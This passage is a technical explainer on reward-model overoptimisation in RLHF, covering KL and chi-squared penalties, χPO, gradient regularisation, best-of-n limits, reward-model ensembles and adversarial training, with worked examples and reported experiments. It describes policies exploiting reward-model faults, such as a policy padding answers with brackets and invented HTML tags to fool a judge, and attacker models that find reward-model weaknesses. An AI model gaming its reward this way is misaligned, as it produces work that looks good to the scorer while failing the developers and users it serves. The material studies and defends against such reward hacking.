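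Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons of the optimised policy's own responses would be a more direct test. This should reduce the fall if the model was originally trained on too few such responses, but help much less if it cannot represent a relevant feature. Even this test would miss features that the judges, whether people or a gold model, fail to account for.

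## Limiting how far the policy moves

The true reward can fall when the policy moves away from responses like those in the reward model's training data. Developers can limit this damage by keeping the policy close to the reference policy. This is also called regularisation, but it restricts the policy rather than a forecasting model's estimates. Every such limit also prevents some real improvement, and the best limit depends on errors in the proxy that developers can't fully observe.

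### The best policy under a KL penalty

The most common limit is a KL penalty with a weight of β, which DPO also assumes. The best policy under this penalty, π\*, is the one from the derivation of DPO:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r is now the proxy reward. To prove that it is the best, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the penalised reward, E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is

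β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π\*. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that information theorists knew this solution long before language models existed.

The formula multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Suppose a policy can give a good answer, a mediocre answer or a rare output that exploits a fault in the reward model. The table shows the best policy at two penalty weights.

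| Output | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1 | 30% | 48% | 32% |
| Mediocre answer | 0 | 0 | 69% | 40% | 10% |
| Exploit | 3 | −1 | 1% | 12% | 58% |
| **Average proxy reward** | | | 0.33 | 0.83 | 2.06 |
| **Average true reward** | | | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.26 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the policy is slightly better than the reference policy. Halving the weight squares the factor for each output, so the exploit's factor rises from about 20 to about 400 and the policy becomes worse than the reference policy. A very strict penalty is safe but achieves little. With a weight of 10, the true reward is 0.31.

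The best weight for the KL penalty is about 1.3, where the true reward is 0.38. A policy that always gave the good answer would get 1, so even with the best penalty the policy misses most of the possible improvement. A developer who saw only the proxy rewards could not find the best weight, because the proxy reward keeps rising as the weight falls.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The KL penalty for making a rare output common is small. Raising an output's probability from p under the reference policy to q adds about q ln(q/p) to the divergence. If an exploit were ten times rarer under the reference policy, raising it to the same q would add only 2.3q nats more. In the example with β = 0.5, the divergence is 2.2 nats, so the penalty is 1.1, which is less than the 1.7 increase in proxy reward.

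Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this weakness is an important cause of overoptimisation. They propose a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1,

where the average is over outputs from the new policy. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Moving all the probability to an output that the reference policy produces once in 100 times gives a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. For an output that appears once in 1,000 times, the figures are 999 and 6.9.

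With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × [1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β],

where r̄ is the reference policy's average proxy reward. (If this makes any probability negative, that output gets zero and the others need adjusting.) The proxy reward now changes an output's probability linearly instead of exponentially, which makes a large difference in the example:

| Penalty | β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Exploit | True reward |
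|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 48% | 40% | 12% | 0.36 |
| KL | 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 58% | −0.26 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 50% | 46% | 4% | 0.46 |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 6% | 0.64 |

The same weight can be stricter under one penalty than the other, so the fairest comparison is between their best results. The best true reward is 0.82 with the chi-squared penalty, at a weight of 0.33, and 0.38 with the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty can still fail if its weight is too low; at 0.02, the policy produces only the exploit.

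The chi-squared penalty does better here because the overrated output is rare and the good answer is common. A penalty based only on the reference policy can't distinguish a rare mistake from a rare excellent answer. If the rare output really were worth 3, the policy with a KL penalty of weight 0.5 would get a reward of 2.06, and the one with a chi-squared penalty would get only 0.89.

### A guarantee based on correlation

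Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how a chi-squared penalty can guarantee that a policy is no worse than the reference policy. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ across the reference policy's outputs. Let G be the policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

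G ≥ [G̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)] / ρ.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, proxy − ρ × true reward, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore account for at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) of the gain in proxy reward, and the rest must come from the true reward.

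Suppose proxy rewards are normally distributed and the policy keeps only the higher-scoring half of its outputs. This doubles the probability of each output it keeps, so χ² is 1, and the proxy reward rises by 0.80 standard deviations. If the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the bound is −0.14, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the bound is negative if the policy keeps only the top 1% of outputs, because χ² is then 99 and the proxy gain is only 2.67.

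The guarantee is conservative because it allows for the worst possible pattern of errors. If both rewards were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, keeping the top half would raise the true reward by 0.64. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, at any correlation below 1, there are cases where some policy would improve both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. In those cases, an optimiser that followed the bound exactly would keep the reference policy and miss the improvement.

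To maximise the bound, developers subtract λ√χ² from the average proxy reward, with

λ = (standard deviation of the proxy reward) × √(1 − ρ²).

A better proxy thus needs a weaker penalty. But estimating ρ requires true-reward labels for a sample of the reference policy's outputs, and the sample may not include the errors that matter. Suppose the proxy is exact except for one response, which the reference policy produces once in every 100,000 outputs and the reward model overrates by 10. If the true reward has a variance of 1, the correlation is about 0.9995. At that correlation, the penalty for always producing the faulty response is about 10, enough to cancel the error. However, a sample of 1,000 labelled responses would have a 99% chance of missing the faulty one. The estimated correlation would then be 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

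#### Tasks with many steps

Small changes in behaviour can add up in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's choices but gradually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. They prove that penalties on the choices alone cannot give a similar guarantee in general. For a chatbot that writes a single response to each prompt, penalising differences in choices is equivalent to penalising differences in occupancy measures.

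They tested the penalties with deliberately faulty proxies. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Without a penalty, the policy stopped a car on a motorway slip road so that motorway traffic never had to slow down for merging cars. The table gives the median true reward of five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose control | Chatbot |
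|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | (same as above) |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | (not tested) |

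Every penalty prevented the large losses. Penalising occupancy mattered most in glucose control, where it achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In pandemic control it achieved only 11%.

Switching from KL to chi-squared made less difference. In a separate comparison of the chatbots, an AI judge preferred the trained policy to the reference policy 52.8% of the time with a chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with a KL penalty. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with win rates between 52.0% and 54.0%. The KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one of the five exploited the reward model.

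These results show what each penalty can achieve with a well-chosen weight. The researchers tried many weights and reported the one with the highest true reward, which developers usually can't do.

### A chi-squared version of DPO

Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to training on preferences without a reward model. DPO represents a response's reward by β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Their method, *chi-squared preference optimisation* (χPO), uses

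β × [π(y)/π_ref(y) + ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The extra term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty on top of the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by as much as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With both penalties, the limit is roughly 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe response worth 0.5. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of recorded comparisons. The fourth response is also worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare response, and those datasets cannot show which of the two is better.

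Suppose the fitted model's guess is wrong. With a weight of 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare response a probability of about 96%, while χPO gives it about 0.5% and nearly always chooses the safe response. DPO does better with a stronger penalty, but even at its best weight, about 0.15, it loses about ten times as much true reward as χPO at 0.05.

χPO's regret relative to any other policy is provably at most roughly proportional to √(C/n), where n is the amount of data and C is 1 plus the other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. C is 2 for a policy that keeps only the best half of the reference policy's responses, and 100 for one that keeps only the best hundredth. Coming as close to the second policy's performance as to the first's could therefore take 50 times as much data. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the largest C of any policy it might learn,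 which can be enormous.

The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the model family contains the best penalised policy. It also requires a suitable penalty weight, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose the ideal weight from data, because the ideal weight depends on the unknown true reward.

In their experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with a baseline, and the table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

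| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, a weight of 0.05 and one pass through the data, DPO and χPO performed about equally well. χPO was much less affected by poor settings, which matters when developers can't measure the true reward. But its win rate also fell after four passes at the higher weight, so it did not remove the problem entirely.

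### Limiting the policy to what the reward model knows

Distance from the reference policy is only a rough guide to where the reward model is accurate. The reward model's training data may include good responses that the reference policy rarely produces, and a distance penalty discourages those too. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the limit on that training data.

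The method trains the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in that data. A token is called supported if, according to these predictions, it could follow the text so far. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm estimates each token's value, meaning the reward that will follow it. The method leaves this calculation unchanged for supported tokens and gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value. The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens but can move freely among the others.

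To check the idea, Dai and colleagues compared the reward model's preferences with those of a gold model. The preferences matched in 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses, but in only 58.1% of those involving responses with an unsupported token. These unsupported responses also became more common as ordinary training progressed. The researchers report that their method prevented overoptimisation caused by unfamiliar responses better than the alternatives they tested.

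They prove that the policy's proxy reward improves at every step until it is the highest possible using only supported tokens. But the reward model still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of supported comparisons, and the policy can exploit those errors. Developers also have to decide what counts as supported, since a language model gives almost every token a probability slightly above zero. A stricter threshold would admit fewer of the reward model's errors but would also exclude more unusual but good responses.

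### Avoiding sharp peaks in the proxy

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) discourage the policy from settling where the proxy reward has a sharp peak, rather than limiting how far it moves. They assume that similar responses have similar true rewards, so if a small change to a response, such as a few extra brackets, greatly raises its proxy reward, the increase is probably an error.

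*Gradient regularisation* subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average proxy reward changes with the policy's parameters. To calculate the effect of this penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in its direction, and computes the gradient again. In one experiment this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

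The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions, using preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano then judged how often the trained policy's responses were better than a set of reference responses. All the reinforcement learning runs also used early stopping.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
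| Early stopping only | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty at every size, by between 1.6 and 6.4 percentage points. The researchers searched for the best strength of each method, so the table compares well-tuned versions of both. Because GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the verdicts, the test would not detect exploitation of that model's biases.

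In experiments on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the final answers, a KL penalty reduced accuracy when the reward was hard to exploit but prevented a collapse when it was easy to exploit. When the reward was based on the program's check and on correct formatting, the penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2%. When a language model was the judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

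Ackermann and colleagues also studied a KL penalty whose reference policy is periodically reset to the current policy. In theory, the best policy after several resets is the same as the best policy under a weaker penalty towards the original reference. But in a summarisation experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, no weight of the ordinary penalty matched the resets. The win rate according to a gold model was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% without them. The course of training can therefore matter as well as the penalty, though resets did not help one of the four models tested.

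The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot, and applies to text only by analogy. It also doesn't cover errors that affect many similar responses equally. If a judge overrates every confident answer by the same amount, the reward has no sharp peak to avoid, and the researchers warn that their method could favour such errors.

### Stopping early

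Early stopping doesn't require changing the training objective, but it does require a measurement to determine when to stop. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiment, DPO's win rate peaked about halfway through the first pass and then declined, so stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty brought no more true reward than early stopping, but the results of Ackermann and colleagues suggest that it can help. Their 3-billion-parameter model's win rate rose by 18 points with early stopping alone and by 26 points when they added a KL penalty. Their smallest model gained nothing from early stopping alone and 4 points with the penalty. In at least some set-ups, a penalty seems able to change which improvements the policy makes before it starts to exploit the reward model.

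Choosing when to stop also requires evidence about the true reward. This can come from enough comparisons to detect a small decline in it. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues instead requires a bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards.

### Limits on selection

With best-of-n, the number of samples sets the limit. The method can't choose a response that it has not drawn, so it can't multiply any response's probability by more than n. In this respect it is closer to a chi-squared penalty than to a KL penalty. Applied to the three-output example, it gives these results:

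| Samples | Chance that the exploit appears | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 8% | 1.10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.27 | −0.27 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3.00 | −1.00 |

The best choice is 8 samples, enough to find a good answer nearly every time but usually too few to find the exploit. The result is far better than the best KL penalty's 0.38.

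*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows how much damage a larger n can do. If the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε², there are cases where best-of-n with N samples has a regret of at least

0.95 × √(Nε²/32).

With an ε of 0.05, this is 0.03 for 10 samples and 0.27 for 1,000. The proof uses a response with a probability of at least 3/N, which appears among N samples at least 95% of the time. With 1,000 samples and the same ε, the reward model could overrate a response with a probability of 3/1,000 by up to 0.91.

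Best-of-n can therefore be close to optimal only if n suits both the reward model's error and the rarity of good responses. Running best-of-n requires no true-reward labels, but estimating ε does, and the estimate can miss rare errors, just as an estimate of a correlation can.

#### Using labels to set the strength

Developers can also make the selection less strict without changing n. In *soft best-of-n*, they draw n responses and choose one at random, using the same kind of exponential weights as Aouad and colleagues. In 2025, Hadi Khalaf and colleagues introduced HedgeTune, which sets the strength of selection using a small set of examples with known true rewards.

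Wang and colleagues treat HedgeTune as a special case of a more general method that also adjusts how much to trust the reference policy. They select responses with probabilities proportional to

π_ref(y)ᵃ × exp(b r(y)),

and choose a and b to maximise the average true reward on labelled examples. HedgeTune corresponds to fixing a at 1 and requiring b to be zero or more. If the proxy is unreliable, b should be small. The general method even allows a negative b, which is useful if the proxy is wrong more often than chance.

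The researchers tested both versions on 200 labelled questions from a multiple-choice science test. The reference policy alone answered 63.4% correctly, and the researchers set the accuracy of an artificial proxy. When the proxy's accuracy was 40% or lower, the version equivalent to HedgeTune set b to zero, so the proxy had no effect. The general method used a negative b to rule out the answers the proxy recommended.

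The same method can combine several models by giving each its own weight. Wang and colleagues combined four language models on school mathematics problems, using 200 questions to set the weights and 1,119 others for testing. One of the four models wrote up to 200 solutions to each question, and the method selected one using the weighted scores of all four.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Best result from ordinary best-of-n | Calibrated pool |
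|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The calibrated pool improved on best-of-n by up to 3.4 percentage points but did not help when the strongest model wrote the solutions. The comparison somewhat favours best-of-n, because the table shows whichever scoring rule worked best for it on the test questions.

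How much work calibration takes depends on how developers obtain the true rewards. For mathematics, 200 correct answers are enough, because a program can check every solution against them. For open-ended tasks, someone would have to score each sampled response, which would mean 40,000 judgements for 200 responses to each of 200 prompts. Developers could score fewer responses per prompt, but they would then be less likely to see the rare responses that cause trouble at large n.

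Calibration works better for selection than for reinforcement learning. In selection, the labelled responses come from the same policy that developers will later use, so developers can measure directly from the labels how often a given setting picks a bad response. Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes, so labels for the reference policy's responses may be of little use for judging responses that appear only later in training.

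## Making the reward harder to exploit

Besides limiting the policy, developers can change the proxy reward itself, either by lowering it where it is likely to be wrong or by training the reward model on better data. If this removes errors, the policy can move further from the reference policy before the true reward starts to fall.

### Planning for the worst case

Operations researchers make decisions more cautious through *distributionally robust optimisation*. The analyst assumes that the true distribution may differ somewhat from the recorded data. For each decision x, the analyst considers every distribution P within a set distance of the data and finds the one under which x would cost most on average. The chosen decision is the one with the cheapest worst case:

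minimise over x: max { E_P[cost of x] : D(P, P̂) ≤ ε }.

P̂ gives each of the n records a probability of 1/n, D measures the distance between two distributions, and the radius ε sets how much error the analyst guards against.

If D is the chi-squared divergence, reweighting the records can raise the average cost by at most √ε times the standard deviation of the cost, by the same inequality that Laidlaw and colleagues use. When the radius is small, this bound is reached, so with ε = ρ/n the worst-case cost is the average plus √ρ standard errors. Suppose that over 100 records one decision has an average cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, while another has an average of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Sample average approximation picks the first. With ρ = 1, the worst-case costs are 11 and 10.7, so the robust method picks the second. The robust method penalises the noisiest estimates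 most, and those are the most likely to look best by chance.

In the 40-asset portfolio problem of Iyengar and colleagues, the analyst had to choose the setting ρ, where ρ = 0 means no protection. The true expected cost was lowest at ρ = 1, but choosing ρ by the average cost on the training data would have given ρ = 0.

A robust decision's score can still be misleading. In a smaller portfolio problem with ten assets and 50 records, the cost estimated from the training data was on average 0.091 below the true cost for the ordinary decision and 0.089 below it for a robust decision with ρ = 3. The analyst would therefore still have to correct the reported cost of the robust decision.

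### Pessimism about preferences

In RLHF, developers are uncertain about the reward function as well as the distribution of outcomes. *Pessimism* applies the same caution to the reward function by scoring an uncertain response with a low estimate of its reward instead of the central estimate.

Suppose response A beat a standard answer in 80 of 100 comparisons, and response B won its only comparison. The Bradley-Terry scores that fit these results best put A ahead of the standard answer by ln 4, or 1.39, and B ahead by an infinite amount. A policy that maximised these scores would choose B. A pessimistic developer would compare the low ends of 95% confidence intervals for the win rates, about 71% for A and 2.5% for B, and choose A. Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy based on the best-fitting reward can fail in this way. A pessimistic policy does better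 if the comparisons cover the kinds of responses that a good policy would give.

Confidence intervals are hard to calculate for a large neural network. In 2024, Zhihan Liu and colleagues derived a method that avoids them. They imagine an adversary who picks the reward function r that is worst for the policy, but who pays a price if r fits the recorded preferences badly. The policy π maximises the lowest value that the adversary can achieve for

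E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + η L(r).

L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the recorded preferences, and η sets how heavily the adversary is penalised for fitting them badly. E_base is the average over baseline responses, such as the preferred ones in the data. Subtracting this average means the adversary gains nothing by lowering every reward by the same amount.

Under suitable conditions, the result is the same if the adversary moves first. For a given r, the derivation of DPO already supplies the best policy, π_r, and the identity r(y) = β ln(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. The first and third terms of the objective then add up to β ln Z. Subtracting the baseline average of r cancels β ln Z, and the adversary's problem becomes

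minimise η L(r) − β E_base[ln π_r(y)] + constant.

The first term is the DPO loss, and the second is the supervised-learning loss for imitating the baseline responses. The second term thus implements caution about the reward by keeping good recorded responses likely, which counters DPO's tendency to move probability to responses that nobody judged.

### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that developers train separately and combine into one score. If one member overrates a response by accident, the others will probably give it ordinary scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three rules for combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Here three reward models score two outputs, and the multiple is 0.5:

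| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Output B | 0.4, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

Output B has the higher mean because one member gives it 3.0, but output A scores higher under the other two rules. The minimum does not overrate an output as long as at least one member does not, but it can reject a good output because a single member underrates it. The variance rule is less strict, but developers have to choose the multiple. The right multiple depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

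The researchers trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They first tested best-of-n with reward models of 44 million parameters. With correct labels, all three rules gave a final gold score about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model. With 25% of the labels reversed, the improvement was about 75%, and of the three rules, only the mean showed overoptimisation.

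With PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance as described earlier. Both rules also helped when each reward model was almost as large as the policy.

#### Errors that the members share

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were more guarded in *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023. They found that ensembles reduced exploitation of reward models but didn't end it, because all the members sometimes rewarded the same irrelevant feature. Ensembles worked better if their members also differed in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, but even these members shared some errors.

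Averaging reward models reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. In the earlier example of a held-out reward model, where half of each model's error variance was shared, a score 4 above average on one model implied an expected true reward only 2 above average. If the mean score of five such models is 4 above average, the expected true reward is 2.5 above, and with infinitely many models it would still be only 2.67 above. The variance penalty doesn't help with the shared error either, because that error doesn't make the models' scores differ.

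Later comparisons have also been less favourable to ensembles. The 2023 experiments compared five reward models with one of the same size, so the ensemble had five times as many parameters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) instead used three smaller models to keep the total size similar. With the variance rule, this ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four summarisation tests, by 7 to 26 percentage points, but better in both tests on general instructions, by 11 and 5 points. The smaller models may not fully explain the worse summarisation results, since larger ones did not improve the ensemble's results for the smallest summarisation policy.

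Disagreement between reward models may also be a poor indicator of quality for ordinary responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared a measure of disagreement between two reward models with gold scores. The correlation was −0.05 for normal responses from the reference policy, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise. It was −0.70 for responses designed to make the two models disagree. Disagreement therefore seems more useful for detecting extreme failures than for ranking responses that all look reasonable.

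### Penalising unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* describes a pessimistic version of best-of-n that needs only one reward model. The researchers train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of a response. They train it only on typical responses from the language model, so it tends to be less accurate on unusual ones. Best-of-n then picks the response with the highest value of

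r(y) − λ × (prediction error for y).

The method reverses an older technique called *curiosity*, which gives a learning system a bonus for reaching situations it can't yet predict. Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled responses but no human judgements.

The researchers tested this "caution" with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then also used it on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

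| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On school mathematics, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder sets, selection worked best without the reward model. Part of the benefit there came from choosing typical answers rather than from correcting the score.

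Two examples show what the predictor had learned. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. The correct solution used the required answer format and the wrong one did not. Format was a useful clue on these problems, but wrong answers can also be formatted correctly.

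The predictor has to be accurate on typical responses and inaccurate on others, so a more powerful one is not always better. A full-sized predictor had about half the training error of a small one, but its accuracy at 512 samples was lower, at 80.2% compared with 82.2%. The choice of representation mattered more than the predictor's size. Accuracy at 512 samples was never above 74.9% when the predictor learned to reproduce the output of a random network, as in an earlier form of curiosity, but it reached 81.0% with the reward model's own features.

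Like any penalty on unfamiliarity, caution can reject a good answer for being unusual, and it doesn't correct errors on familiar answers. The experiments also cover only best-of-n, and under reinforcement learning a policy might find unusual responses that the predictor happens to reproduce well.

### Discounting fragile updates

In GRPO and similar methods, a response's *advantage* is its score compared with the average for its group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Ono and colleagues argue that a reward model often does harm by getting the sign of the advantage wrong. Their method estimates how easily each response's sign could flip and gives less weight to responses whose sign could flip more easily.

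The last step of a typical reward model multiplies a list of internal features, h(y), by a list of weights, w. If h̄ is the average of the features over the group, the advantage is

A = w · (h(y) − h̄).

Changing the weights by an amount of length δ changes A by at most δ‖h(y) − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse the sign therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h(y) − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which gives the advantage's least favourable value if the weights could be wrong by up to ε. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 1, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second becomes −1, so training makes the second response less likely. Ono and colleagues adjust ε for each batch so that the advantages of a fixed share of the responses,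 40% in one experiment, change sign.

They compared the method with ordinary training using a version of GRPO and with two other defences. Dai and colleagues' method limits the policy to tokens that the reward model's training data support. AdvPO optimises a pessimistic reward but needs that data to calculate it. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

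| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Supported tokens only | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
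| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Advantage-sign method | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The advantage-sign method performed best in five of the six settings. On instruction following, ordinary training made both policies worse, while this method improved them, though the larger policy's gain was within the variation between runs. The researchers chose every method's settings using the gold model's evaluations, which developers of a real system could not do.

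During ordinary training on summaries, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. With the new method it stayed around 60%. Ordinary training's highest gold score was below the new method's final score, so even perfect early stopping would not have closed the gap. The new method added almost no time per training step, but it still needed the KL penalty. When the researchers cut the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold score collapsed with both methods.

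The calculation covers only errors in the final layer's weights, although Δ also predicted fairly well which signs would survive random changes to the whole reward model (rank correlation 0.72). A more basic limit is that a stable sign can still be wrong. If a reward model has learned from thousands of examples to prefer long answers, small changes to its weights will not reverse that preference.

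### Training on attacks

Developers can also look for a reward model's mistakes before the policy finds them. Bukharin and colleagues train a separate language model, the attacker, to write responses that the target reward model likes and a second reward model dislikes. If R₁ and R₂ are the two models' scores, the attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the reference policy's average for that prompt, and R₁ − C otherwise.

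The constant C is large enough that missing the threshold is always worse than meeting it. The researchers gave the second model's score 8 to 12 times the weight of the first. In an ablation with equal weights, the share of successful attacks in a test with a gold model fell from 93% to 16%, because equal weights let the attacker use responses that both models score highly but one scores higher.

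The attacks worked on large, highly ranked reward models. In a blind test, people agreed that the higher-scoring response was worse in 100% of the examined attacks on a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork. The figures for two Nvidia models with 70 and 340 billion parameters were 83% and 79%. Training a policy for too long against the same reward models produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time. Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nvidia model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation.

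To repair a reward model, the researchers pair each attack with an ordinary response of above-average score and label the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer work. No person checks the new labels, so an attack that is a good response is mislabelled.

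Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. The best gold score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. This fits other evidence that accuracy on fixed responses poorly predicts what happens under optimisation.

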